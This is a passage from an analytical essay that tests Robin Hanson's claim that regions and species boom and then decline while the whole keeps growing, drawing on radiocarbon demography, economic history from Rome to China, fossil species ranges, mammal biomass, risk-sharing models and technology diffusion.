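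A rate this low requires births and deaths to balance almost exactly. Zahid and colleagues calculate that it takes 4.11 births per woman, and that 4.15 would have doubled the growth rate. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) distrust such calculations in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, because the long-run rate may have little to do with how many children people had. Most hunter-gatherer populations that anthropologists have observed grew by 1% to 2% a year, and historical records show growth of up to 3%. Even at 1%, a hundred people would become a billion in about 1,600 years, so hunter-gatherer populations must have crashed repeatedly.

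Tax records show such a crash among the Sámi of northern Finland. The number of taxpayers grew rapidly and then collapsed between 1645 and 1655, while communities complained of hunger and a shortage of game. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years and generated artificial radiocarbon dates from it. The curve built from those dates showed only slow changes in the average population. Radiocarbon therefore misses most short booms, so prehistoric growth was probably even less steady than the European curves suggest.

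Heaton, Al-assam and Bard (2025), in *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation*, say that archaeologists should stop using the curves altogether. The method converts each date separately, even though the samples come from one population, so irregularities in the carbon record can create false peaks. They consider both the simulation tests behind the European booms and the error margins for Wyoming and Colorado unreliable.

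The samples may be unrepresentative too. Crema (2022), in *Statistical Inference of Prehistoric Demography from Frequency Distributions of Radiocarbon Dates*, notes that archaeologists are especially keen to date the first farmers' sites, which could create a false boom. Researchers often group dates from the same site to avoid counting one well-studied village many times, but this counts occupied places instead of people. If a village of two hundred splits into ten hamlets of twenty, the count rises tenfold even though the population has not changed.

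But an interest in the first farmers can't explain the later booms in the same regions. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* also compares the curves with evidence from cemeteries, which doesn't depend on counting dates. A high proportion of young skeletons indicates a high birth rate. The two broadly agree about the boom. The cemeteries also show a dip afterwards, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

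Ancient DNA provides stronger evidence of one collapse. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues, 2026) studies 132 people from a communal tomb at Bury, north of Paris. Local people stopped using the tomb around 3000 BC, and a different group later reopened it. The researchers found no relatives across the two groups, and over 80% of the later group's ancestry came from farther south. Forest had regrown between the two periods of use, and some of the dead had carried plague. A sharp fall in population would explain these findings. But farmers had reached the area two thousand years earlier, so this collapse was not the end of their first boom.

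Not every regional boom ended in decline. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds a clear boom and a long decline in the central Mediterranean, where population peaked about 7,500 years ago. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* finds a continuous rise in central Europe and southern Scandinavia, with no steep fall afterwards. Archaeologists have good evidence that some regional populations collapsed, but much weaker evidence that collapse was the normal result of adopting farming.

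Even if these collapses are unrelated, growth elsewhere can offset them, so the world can look steadier than its regions. Kondor and colleagues find that a region's radiocarbon curve typically varies by 25% or more around its average. If twelve equally large regions each varied by 25% independently, their total would vary by only about 7%. Averaging therefore explains part of the contrast Hanson draws between the world and its regions.

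### Golden ages before industry

The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls the booms of recorded history efflorescences. In *Efflorescences and Economic Growth in World History* (2002), he defines one as a fairly sharp, often unexpected rise in population and output, usually accompanied by political expansion and new institutions. His examples include north-western Europe in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, the Dutch golden age and eighteenth-century China. He thinks such periods were common, and that most ended when a crisis struck or when people had fully exploited the new techniques and growth levelled off. Industrial Britain differed because its engineers kept finding improvements.

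Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, also rejects the idea that nothing much happened before 1800. He estimates how much energy people used per day in the region that used the most at the time. The amount has risen overall for sixteen thousand years, but fell between 1200 and 1000 BC and again between AD 100 and 600. It regained its Roman level only around 1100, in China.

Morris estimated in 2004 that total consumption in classical Greece grew by 0.6–0.9% a year between 800 and 300 BC. About 0.1 percentage points of this was growth per person. The rest came from population growth, as Greeks founded cities around the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. The historian Josiah Ober puts the Greek world at about eight million people in the late fourth century BC, roughly 6% of Kremer's estimate of world population. After Alexander's conquests, Greek cities flourished farther east,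 but archaeologists find far fewer occupied farms in much of southern Greece by early Roman times. This probably reflects an absolute decline in the old centre, though not in the Greek-speaking world as a whole.

Rome's share was much larger, but most of it came from conquest. Adding Egypt to the empire greatly raised Rome's share of the world without making the world richer. Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen estimate the empire had about 70 million people in the mid-second century, perhaps a quarter of humanity. The historian Richard Saller thinks the empire's income per person grew by less than 0.1% a year.

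The western half of the empire then declined in absolute terms on almost every measure. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to a few tens of thousands. Lead pollution in Greenland's ice, much of it from Roman silver smelting, fell sharply around the time of the Antonine plague of AD 165 and stayed low for centuries.

Under the Song dynasty, China's population roughly doubled between the late tenth and early twelfth centuries, to more than 100 million, or about 30% of the world total. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that iron output rose sixfold between 806 and 1078. Income per person was high for the time, but Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li found in 2018 that it fluctuated instead of rising steadily. The Song lost northern China to invaders in 1127, and the Mongol conquests then reduced the population by about a quarter, another absolute fall.

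The Dutch boom ended more gently, with a decline in share of world output and income per person but not in total output. According to Maddison's *The World Economy*, Dutch output grew by nearly 0.9% a year between 1500 and 1700, while world output grew by 0.2%. The Dutch share rose from 0.3% to 1.1%. Over the next 120 years, Dutch output grew slightly while world output nearly doubled, so the Dutch share fell to 0.6%. Dutch income per person fell by about a seventh.

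Bret Devereaux, a historian of Rome, makes a similar distinction in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). He says that world population has grown more or less continuously since farming began, but that regions have suffered enormous losses from plagues. In Kremer's figures, however, world population doesn't grow at all for several centuries. Devereaux adds that populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually arrived before people ran out of land. A boom could still contribute to its own end, because crowded cities and busy trade routes spread disease.

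### Shrinking less often

Stephen Broadberry and John Wallis explain why outright falls became less common. In *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance* (2017), they use yearly estimates of income per person that go back to the thirteenth century for some European countries. They separate the years in which income grew from the years in which it shrank. Long-run growth then depends on four numbers:

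long-run growth = (share of years growing × average growth) − (share of years shrinking × average shrinkage)

Broadberry and Wallis's "Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance" (2017) finds that long-run performance improved mainly because economies shrank less often and by less. Growth in good years did not speed up, and typically slowed. Medieval economies could grow quickly for years at a time, but then lost most of what they had gained. Italy and Spain were not much richer per person in 1800 than they had been around 1300. Britain and the Netherlands had their own setbacks, but kept more of their gains.

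Poor countries still shrink more often than rich ones, and by more. Wallis, Douglass North and Barry Weingast compared the two groups in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), using data since 1950. The poorest countries grew in 56% of years, by an average of 5.4%, and shrank by an average of 4.9% in the others. Rich countries without large oil revenues grew in 84% of years, by an average of only 3.9%, and shrank by an average of 2.3% in the others. These figures imply long-run growth of about 0.9% a year for the poor countries and 2.9% for the rich ones.

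Income per person can rise even when total output falls. The Black Death reduced England's total output but raised income per person, because the survivors had more land each. Broadberry and Wallis measure income per person, so their figures would record that as growth. Their results therefore understate how often whole regional economies shrank before modern times.

They consider a smaller role for farming, new technology, changes in population and less frequent war as causes, but put most weight on institutions. If the main change was that countries learned to avoid shrinking, a boom never had to end in an absolute fall. All economies faced that danger, and it has since become much smaller in rich countries.

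### Britain and the United States

Davidson says that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. This matches Maddison's estimates for the United Kingdom, which are 1.1% in 1500 and about 9.4% in 1900. Broadberry and four colleagues later estimated that England in 1500 was about 50% richer per person than Maddison thought, which would lower the multiple to perhaps six or seven. Over the four centuries, Britain grew only about 0.55 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, so its history is a poor guide to how fast an AI leader could achieve a similar rise.

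Britain's share of world output then fell to 6.5% in 1950 and is now about 2% at comparable prices. But its output is about seventeen times what it was in 1870. Output fell by almost a quarter after the First World War, partly because most of Ireland left the United Kingdom, and by about a tenth in 2020, but it recovered both times. Britain's decline has therefore been a loss of share, along with slower growth in recent decades.

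The United States' share of world output rose from 1.8% in 1820 to 27% in 1950, as its economy grew about 2.1 percentage points a year faster than the world's. About two-thirds of that lead came from faster population growth, through immigration, large families and expansion across the continent. The rest came from faster growth in income per person.

Between 1950 and 1973, the United States' share of world output fell even though its growth had not slowed. Its output grew by 3.9% a year, the same rate as between 1870 and 1913, but world growth had risen to 4.9%. At comparable prices, the US share fell to 22% by 1973 and is now about 15%, though it is still about a quarter at market exchange rates. US growth has since slowed too, and the IMF forecasts 2.3% for 2026.

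The American record also weakens the first half of Hanson's claim, that the longest sustained exponential growth belongs to the world. In the period with good figures, the United States has grown exponentially for longer than the world has. Across the five periods into which Maddison divides the years from 1820 to 1998, American growth stayed between 2.8% and 4.2% a year, while world growth ranged from 0.9% to 4.9%. American income per person has been steadier still, growing at close to 2% a year since 1870 despite the Depression, when output fell by more than a quarter. Hanson could answer that his farming mode lasted for thousands of years, but the evidence that its growth was steady is poor.

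### The postwar surges in Asia

Japan's output grew by more than 9% a year between 1950 and 1973. By 1990 its share of world output had nearly tripled, from 3.0% to 8.6%. Growth then fell to around 1% a year or less, and Japan's share is now a little over 3%, about what it was in 1950. But Japan produces about eighteen times as much as it did then, and its people are among the richest in the world.

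South Korea's economy grew by about 8% a year from 1960 until the Asian financial crisis of 1997. It shrank by around 5% in 1998 and recovered within about a year. It now grows at around 2% a year, slower than the world economy, so its share of world output is slowly falling from a peak of just under 2%.

China's boom has been bigger than either. According to official statistics, output grew by an average of more than 9% a year in the four decades after 1978. Several economists think these figures are too high, but even growth two percentage points lower would be exceptional for such a large country. China now produces nearly a fifth of world output, adjusted for price differences between countries.

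Whether China's share of world output is already falling depends on the measure. At market exchange rates, it peaked at about 18% in 2021 and had dropped to about 17% by 2024, mainly because of inflation abroad and a weaker currency. At comparable prices, which better measure how much countries actually produce, it is still rising, so the only decline so far is in China's growth rate.

China also shows that a decline need not be final. On Maddison's estimates, it produced a third of world output in 1820 and less than 5% in 1950. Its output shrank during the Taiping Rebellion of the mid-nineteenth century and was barely higher in 1950 than in 1820, while the rest of the world's output grew about elevenfold. By 2025 China had regained more than half of its 1820 share.

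### Why fast growers slow down

Very fast growth seldom lasts, partly because of regression to the mean. The fastest-growing countries in any decade usually include some that had good luck, such as a rise in the price of their exports. Their luck is unlikely to be as good in the next decade, so on average their growth slows towards that of other countries.

*Good Policy or Good Luck?* (1993), by William Easterly, Michael Kremer, Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, compared how fast income per person grew in the same countries in successive decades. The correlation was only 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 would mean that growth in one decade perfectly predicted growth in the next. Features that might explain growth, such as levels of education, were much more persistent, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9. Lasting differences between countries could therefore explain only a small part of the differences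 in growth over a decade.

Pritchett and Summers returned to the subject in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), written when many people expected China and India to keep growing rapidly for decades. They studied periods when income per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median period lasted nine years, and growth then typically fell to about 2%, close to the world average. China's boom had already lasted longer than almost any other, and they thought a sharp slowdown there was more likely than most forecasters assumed.

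China and India have since grown faster than a quick return to the average would imply. In the decade after 2013, China's income per person officially grew 5% to 6% a year, and India's about 5%. China has slowed, as Pritchett and Summers expected, but gradually. India's economy is still growing at 7%. Two countries don't refute a regularity found in more than a hundred, but these two contain over a third of the world's people, so their growth greatly affects shares of world output.

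Some small countries have fared far worse. After companies found oil off its coast in the 1990s, Equatorial Guinea became one of the fastest-growing economies in the world. Its economy then shrank by more than a third between 2012 and 2023 as oil production declined. Economies still sometimes shrink after a boom, especially in countries that depend on one resource.

Regression to the mean in growth rates does not reduce a country's share of world output, which matters for Hanson's claim. Suppose a country with 1% of world output grows four points faster than the rest for nine years and then slows to the world average. Its share rises to about 1.4% and stays there. It would lose that gain only if it grew more slowly than the world, as Britain and Japan later did. Pritchett and Summers's results therefore suggest that booms end, but not that regions lose the share they gained.

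### The episodes compared

The table uses population shares for the three earliest episodes and shares of output at comparable prices for the others. Each growth figure is the place's annual growth rate minus the world average, in percentage points. The growth figures for Greece and Song China are very rough.

| Episode | Growth above the world average | Duration | Peak share of the world | How it ended |
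|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Greece, 800–300 BC | 0.5–0.8 points | 500 years | About 6% | Probable absolute fall in the old centre |
| Rome, 200 BC–AD 165 | Not known; mostly conquest | 365 years | About 25% | Absolute fall, especially in the west |
| Song China, 980–1120 | About 0.3 points | 140 years | About 30% | Absolute fall |
| Dutch Republic, 1500–1700 | 0.7 points | 200 years | 1.1% | Loss of share; output almost flat |
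| Britain, 1500–1900 | 0.5 points | 400 years | About 9% | Loss of share |
| United States, 1820–1950 | 2.1 points | 130 years | 27% | Loss of share, later slower growth |
| Japan, 1950–1990 | 2.6 points | 40 years | About 9% | Slower growth and loss of share |
| South Korea, 1960–1997 | About 4.5 points | 37 years | Just under 2% | Slower growth, then loss of share |
| China, 1978 to the present | About 5 points | 48 years | Nearly 20%, still rising | Slower growth so far |

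Hanson is right about premodern booms if decline means an outright fall, though the Dutch are a partial exception. He is also right about every completed boom since, if decline means a smaller share of world output. None of these places came to produce half of world output, not even the United States, which kept its lead for 130 years. But he is wrong if he means that rich economies eventually shrink. Britain and the United States have both grown for two centuries without a lasting fall.

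The reason for losing share changed as well. Rome and Song China lost share because they collapsed. The United States lost share between 1950 and 1973 because Japan, western Europe and others grew faster, even though its own growth was as fast as ever. If those countries had grown as slowly as they did before the First World War, the American share would have kept rising.

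## The rise and fall of species, and the human exception

Hanson names species alongside civilisations as parts of the world that speed up for a time and then decline. Species seem at first to be the better example, because nearly every species that ever lived has died out, while rich economies have lost share without shrinking. In *What are patterns of rise and decline?*, Raulo, Rojas and colleagues (2023) trace to Herodotus the idea that civilisations grow up, age and die, and describe similar curves for species, musical styles and industries. They leave the causes to later research, though, and similar curves can have unrelated causes.

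### How widely a species occurs over its lifetime

Palaeontologists cannot count the members of a fossil species, so they measure its occupancy, the proportion of fossil sites from a given period that contain it. Foote, Crampton and colleagues (2007), in *Rise and Fall of Species Occupancy in Cenozoic Fossil Mollusks*, measured occupancy for New Zealand molluscs over the past 66 million years. On average, a species' occupancy rose until about halfway through its existence, peaked briefly and then fell.

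*The rise and fall of species* (Liow and Stenseth, 2007) used a database of deep-sea sediments to follow four groups of plankton, whose shells pile up on the ocean floor, and found a rise and fall there too. The rise and the fall need not be equally fast. A new species might spread slowly at first because it has trouble getting established, or it might spread fast and fade slowly. Raulo and colleagues consider the second pattern typical.

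Pigot, Owens and Orme (2012), in *Speciation and Extinction Drive the Appearance of Directional Range Size Evolution*, doubted that such curves reveal any real tendency to rise and fall. They re-examined 140 extinct species from the New Zealand data. Because many appeared in only three geological stages, the researchers divided each species' existence into thirds and noted when its range was largest. About 57% peaked in the middle third.

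They then simulated species whose ranges grew or shrank at random, and some simulations produced the same rise and fall. Most new species start with a small range. Those that shrink straight away leave few fossils or none, so the data mostly contain species that happened to expand first. The original study had also left out species that are still alive, so every range in the data had to end at zero. Lists of completed regional booms have the same problem. The simulations matched the molluscs only when new species started small or ranges changed quickly, so they don't prove that the real changes were random, but they do show that a rise and fall alone is not evidence that anything drives successful species down.

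A decline is also a weak predictor of what happens next. Smith, Kocsis and Kiessling (2025), in *Occupancy history influences extinction risk of fossil marine microplankton groups*, found that a small range and a shrinking range both raise a plankton species' risk of extinction. But their best model explained only about 15% of the variation in which species died out and when.

### Why species stop spreading

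In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that a group's chance of dying out doesn't depend on how long it has existed. He explained this with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. A species' competitors keep adapting, so it has to as well, and past success gives it no lasting protection. Later researchers found that age often does matter. But *Age-dependent extinction and the neutral theory of biodiversity*, by Saulsbury, Parins-Fukuchi and colleagues, reports that the risk is usually highest for young species, so species don't wear out with age as bodies do.

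Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth (2017), in *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*, investigated what ends the expansion of genera (groups of closely related species), using large mammals from North America, Europe and the Turkana Basin in East Africa. For each period, they calculated what proportion of genera were at their peak and what proportion disappeared. They measured competition by the average number of genera at each site, and tracked the environment by the height of the animals' teeth, which indicates how productive the local vegetation was.

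| Region and number of periods | Peaks with competition | Peaks with environment | Extinctions with competition | Extinctions with environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 18 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Europe, 13 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Turkana, 6 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Random simulation, 18 | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.14 | 0.12 |

The table gives correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match. Genera tended to peak when sites were crowded, while extinctions coincided mainly with environmental change. Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest that competitors stop a group from spreading, and that environmental change drives it extinct once it has become rare. The evidence is weak, especially for Turkana, where all the measures are correlated with one another. With only six periods, correlations in the random simulations typically vary by about 0.4 in either direction.

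If they are right, species lose their leads for a different reason from the one Hanson emphasizes for economies, which is copying. Mammals of different genera can't copy each other's teeth or legs, but their rivals evolve improvements of their own. So keeping improvements private doesn't guarantee a permanent lead. It may still protect a temporary one, since evolution usually takes many thousands of years to produce a serious rival and Bostrom's AI project needs only months.

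Being widespread doesn't help a species to spread further, either. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, compared the largest ranges that different mammal species reached. In the main orders, such as rodents and carnivores, a range 1,000 km wide was about as likely to widen by another kilometre as a range 10 km wide. An extra kilometre is a smaller proportional gain for a species that is already widespread. Widening a square range from 10 to 11 km adds 21% to its area, while widening it from 100 to 101 km adds 2%. Species that spread like this don't grow exponentially, let alone at the accelerating rate that Davidson describes for large economies.

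Humans and their extinct relatives may be an exception. Among them, the wider a species' range was, the more likely it was to widen further. Žliobaitė warns that the data are few and uncertain, and that the pattern weakens when researchers sort the fossils into fewer species.

### What the growing whole would be

Countries' outputs add up to world product. It is less obvious what species add up to.

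One possibility is energy. Van Valen described evolution as a zero-sum game in which species compete for a limited supply of energy, nearly all of it from sunlight. If the supply is constant, the average growth rate, weighted by each species' share, is zero. Whenever a new species takes some of the energy, the established ones must together lose the same amount. Species would then rise and fall with no overall growth to compare theirs with.

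Living mass is another possibility, but it depends on how much plants can grow, and it can stay level or fall for long periods. Our World in Data estimates that the mass of all land mammals fell from about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago to about 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago.

The number of species has certainly grown, because all known life descends from a single ancestor. If that ancestor lived 3.5 billion years ago and there are now ten million species, the number has doubled about every 150 million years on average. As with human population before 1500, we can't tell from the average whether growth was steady. Some palaeontologists, including Michael Benton, think that diversity has grown roughly exponentially as life has moved into new habitats. Others follow Jack Sepkoski, whose models show diversity levelling off as the seas fill with species. Others suspect that much of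 the apparent rise in recent periods comes from better sampling.

One possible error is called the pull of the recent. If a clam is alive today and has fossils 40 million years old, palaeontologists count it as present throughout the time in between, even if they have found no fossils from that time. They count an extinct clam only up to its last known fossil. This makes recent periods look richer than they were, and some researchers had attributed up to half of the rise in marine diversity over the past 66 million years to it.

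Jablonski, Roy and colleagues (2003), in *The Impact of the Pull of the Recent*, tested this on bivalves, such as clams and oysters. Of 958 living genera and subgenera with a fossil record, 906 have left fossils from roughly the past five million years, so palaeontologists would have counted them almost up to the present from fossils alone. Womack, Crampton and Hannah (2020) cite estimates that the effect is below 5% for both bivalves and four-limbed animals, and say the large increases may be real.

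But other biases remain, because some periods have yielded far more fossils than others. Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues corrected for this in *Phanerozoic Trends in the Global Diversity of Marine Invertebrates*, and most of the rise disappeared. They found less than twice as many genera in the past 23 million years as in the middle of the Palaeozoic era, around 400 million years ago.

Even clearly exponential growth in the number of species would not give Hanson the contrast he needs between a growing whole and its fading parts. A species adds one to the count whether it is common or rare, so the count doesn't grow when a species spreads. This makes the contrast much harder to find in biology than in economics.

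### One species against the other mammals

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, about as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Over the same period, the mass of wild mammals on land and at sea fell by about 70%, to 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) puts wild mammals at about 5% of total mammal mass in 2020. The 1850 figures are reconstructions, and nobody counted whales at the time, but the change is so large that even big errors would not reverse it.

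Over 170 years, the ratio of humans and their animals to wild mammals rose from 1 to 1 to about 18 to 1. That is equivalent to growing 1.7 percentage points a year faster than wild mammals. About one point came from the growth of humans and their animals, and the rest from the decline of wild populations. By contrast, when Britain and the United States gained share of world output, the rest of the world was usually growing too.

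The earlier part of the rise was far slower. The four million people Kremer estimates for 10,000 BC would have weighed about 0.2 million tonnes. If wild mammals weighed as much then as they did in 1850, humans started at about a thousandth of their mass. To match them by 1850, humans and their livestock had to grow only about 0.06 percentage points a year faster. They kept this up for nearly twelve thousand years, much longer than any region in the economic record has outgrown the world.

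Total mammal mass nearly tripled after 1850, from 400 to 1,160 million tonnes, but only because the mass of humans and their animals grew. The combined mass of all other mammals fell, and tracking only the total would miss this decline.

Eight billion people at 50 kg each weigh 400 million tonnes, about a third of the total for all mammals. Most of the rest is livestock, which multiplied because people found it useful. The result also depends on the choice of whole, because humans and their livestock have outgrown the other mammals but not life in total. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that humans make up about a ten-thousandth of the carbon in living things, most of which is in plants.

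### What one case can show

Hanson thinks humans got ahead because of culture, not bigger brains. In the 2024 debate he said that human brains were not that much bigger than other animals', and that people had had them for half a million years. In his view, the change came when people began to pass on what they learned, so innovations could spread and accumulate. That would make human history another example of a whole that grew together.

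Shapira thinks brains matter more. He argues that every new idea has to occur in somebody's brain, and that apes with better brains would soon have a better culture. He also mentions AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone, without the generations of shared knowledge that human players depend on. This example doesn't show much about growth in general, because a program can play itself at chess millions of times in a day, while most practical knowledge requires slower experiments. Shapira's stronger point is that the apes had no share in human growth.

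These accounts are easier to reconcile than the debate suggests. Humans outgrew other mammals because ideas spread among humans but hardly at all to other species. Without that spread, humans would have grown as slowly as their relatives, and chimpanzees might have grown too if they had been able to adopt farming. So Hanson can be right that diffusion drives growth, even though in this case it helped a small part of the animal world outgrow the rest.

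Humans have not yet declined, and a later decline wouldn't change the fact that they and their livestock already make up most of the mass of all mammals. Hanson could reply that humans might still decline, since Raulo and colleagues point out that a full curve is visible only in retrospect. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and many mammal species last a million years or more. But if a possible future decline is enough to defend the claim, no living species could ever be a counterexample.

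A single case shows that a small part can outgrow a much larger whole, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Only a species with an advanced culture could ask the question, so whoever asks it will always find at least one success. The success rate also depends on which species one counts. It looks tiny among mammals, which include more than 6,000 living species and many more extinct ones. But only a few species, such as Neanderthals and modern humans, are known to have built up a complex culture over many generations, and one of those few took over.

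In 2008 Hanson accepted that early humans had displaced their rivals, but argued that first movers have gained less in each transition since. The human case is therefore stronger evidence against his general claim about parts and wholes than against his forecast. The forecast could still be right despite one early takeover, if later leaders did find it harder to keep others out.

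## Why parts of the world tend to grow together

Humans outgrew other mammals while sharing almost none of their ideas with them. Regions of the human economy are much more closely linked, because people send food, money and settlers between them, copy each other's techniques, and trade. Ecologists and economists have modelled each of these links, and in all of the models linked regions end up growing at the same rate. They can still differ in size, since in the models of copying and trade a region can become very large before its growth slows to match the rest.

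### Sharing good and bad luck

Gains and losses of the same percentage don't cancel out. An economy that grows by 50% and then shrinks by 50% ends at 75% of its original size. A region whose output swings up and down therefore grows more slowly in the long run than the average of its yearly growth rates.

Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, calculate how much of this loss regions can avoid by sharing. They wrote mainly about living cells, but they say the mathematics applies equally to the wealth of societies. Let m be a region's average growth per period and v the variance of that growth, which measures how widely it swings. On its own, the region grows in the long run at about

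m − v/2

Now suppose that N such regions, each with its own independent luck, put their output together at the end of every period and divide it equally. Good luck in one place offsets bad luck in another, so the variance falls to v/N. Each region then grows at about

m − v/(2N)

For example, suppose that in each round a region's output multiplies by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the expected output grows by 5% a round. But one good round and one bad round together multiply output by 0.9, so a region on its own shrinks by about 5% a round in the long run. After 100 rounds, the typical region has about half a per cent of its original output. The average over a huge number of such regions would be more than 130 times the starting value, because a few would have been extraordinarily lucky.

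If three regions share equally after each round, their output multiplies by 1.5 when all three are lucky, by 1.2 when two are, by 0.9 when one is and by 0.6 when none is. The probabilities are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the typical growth per round is

1.5^(1/8) × 1.2^(3/8) × 0.9^(3/8) × 0.6^(1/8) ≈ 1.016

or about 1.6%.

| Regions sharing equally | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% |
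| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 4.0% |
| No limit | 5.0% |

Hanson contrasts a world that keeps growing with regions that boom and then decline. In this example, isolated regions decline and connected ones grow, although all the regions are equally productive and the group has no source of growth that its members lack. Adding up the regions' output does not by itself produce growth. If three regions never shared, their total output would be smoother than any one region's, but in the long run it would also shrink by about 5% a round.

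Ecologists have found something similar in animal populations. They call a habitat a sink if a population living only there would die out. *Populations can persist in an environment consisting of sink habitats only* (Jansen and Yoshimura, 1998) showed that a population can survive even if every habitat it uses is a sink, as long as conditions fluctuate and the animals spread their offspring suitably. Suppose numbers in one habitat always fall by 10% a year, while in another they multiply by 2.5 in good years and 0.3 in bad ones. If good and bad years are equally common, a population confined to the second habitat shrinks by about 13% a year in the long run, but one that divides itself equally between the two habitats every year grows by about 1%.

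*Global stability of an age-structured population model on several temporally variable patches* gives migratory birds as an example of species that may depend entirely on sinks. They can't raise enough young in one of their habitats, and too many would die if they spent the winter in the other. Biologists have also kept laboratory groups of the single-celled organism *Paramecium aurelia* alive for many generations, even though every group would have died out alone. The groups did better when good conditions tended to last for a while and didn't come and go everywhere at once.

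Resettlement can do the same for human populations. The newcomers at Bury, for example, seem to have moved into largely abandoned land.

### When sharing stops helping

Sharing works only if regions have different luck. Peters and Adamou show that if the luck of any two regions has a correlation of ρ, growth can't exceed m − ρv/2, however many regions share. In the example with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.6, a correlation of one half prevents growth even with an unlimited number of regions. A pandemic or a world war can hit nearly every region at once, leaving few with good luck to share.

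The regions also have to be fairly similar, because a fast-growing region loses by sharing if its partner is slow enough. For two regions with equally variable growth, Peters and Adamou's formula implies that the faster one gains only if its average growth exceeds the other's by less than v/2. If output typically varies by 20 percentage points from year to year, as it might in a farming region that depends on one harvest, v/2 is two percentage points, so the region could gain by sharing with a much slower neighbour. If output varies by three points, which is closer to a modern rich economy, v/2 is less than a twentieth of a percentage point. Sharing output to even out luck therefore gives modern economies little reason to stay together, and a region whose output doubled every year would lose enormously by dividing it equally with the rest of the world.

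Most regions also have links with only a few others. *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019) models sharing among members of a network. If all members share fully, they converge on the same growth rate, even if they would have grown at different rates alone. But whether they benefit from sharing depends on who is linked to whom and how much the members differ.

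Real regions seldom divide their output equally. The nearest equivalents are famine relief, loans, migration and, within a country, taxes that pay for spending elsewhere. Peters and Adamou also leave out the cost of running a system for sharing output, which they say could outweigh the benefit, and they assume that growth never runs into a limit. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) warns that this kind of model fits poorly where space or resources are scarce. This seriously limits its use for farming societies, which had the most bad luck to share but were often short of land.

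### How long new techniques take to spread

Hanson emphasizes copying most, and economists have measured how long it takes. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that, on average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extends the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 42 years.

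| Technology | Year of invention | Average years until adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 |
| Railways (passengers) | 1825 | 73 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 |
| Synthetic fibre | 1931 | 29 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |

Comin and Mestieri did not have a recorded adoption date for every country, so they estimated dates from figures such as the number of telephones in each year, which typically rise steeply at first and then more slowly. If a country's curve has the same shape as that of the United States but lies 30 years to the right, the telephone probably arrived there 30 years later. For about a tenth of the countries, the estimated arrival date of the telegraph is earlier than its invention. Comin and Mestieri allowed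 for a margin of error and discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

The fall in the lags also comes partly from how they are measured. A technology's average lag includes only the countries that have adopted it, so in 2017 the lag for an invention of 1983 could be at most 34 years. But this can't explain why the telephone spread so much faster than the spindle, because both had existed for over a century.

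Lags in adopting technology fell the most in poorer countries. Comin and Mestieri compare 17 rich countries, which they call Western although Japan is one of them, with the rest of the world. According to their fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 reached the rest of the world about 42 years after it reached the West. For one invented in 1983, the difference was between three and four years.

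But once technologies arrive, people in poorer countries use them much less. A country may have had telephones for decades and still have very few for the size of its economy. Comin and Mestieri find that, after allowing for income and late arrival, the rest of the world uses the average technology about half as intensively as the West. This gap has widened, with the fitted trend falling from 55% of the Western level for technologies invented in 1820 to about 24% for those invented in 1983.

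More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging for poorer countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, adds newer digital and renewable-energy technologies, for a total of 31. It finds that the average adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. Developing economies still use the average technology only 53% as intensively as advanced ones, but the gap seems to be narrowing for the newest technologies.

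### A model of catching up

A simple model shows how copying can make countries grow at the same rate. Suppose that a leading country's technology, A, improves at the rate g. A follower invents nothing and only copies, and it copies faster the further behind it is:

growth of follower's technology = c × ln(A/B)

Here B is the follower's level of technology and c is the speed of copying. A follower that is nearly level with the leader has little to copy, so it grows more slowly than the leader and falls behind. One that is very far behind has a lot to copy and grows faster. In between is a gap at which they grow equally fast, where

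B/A = e^(−g/c)

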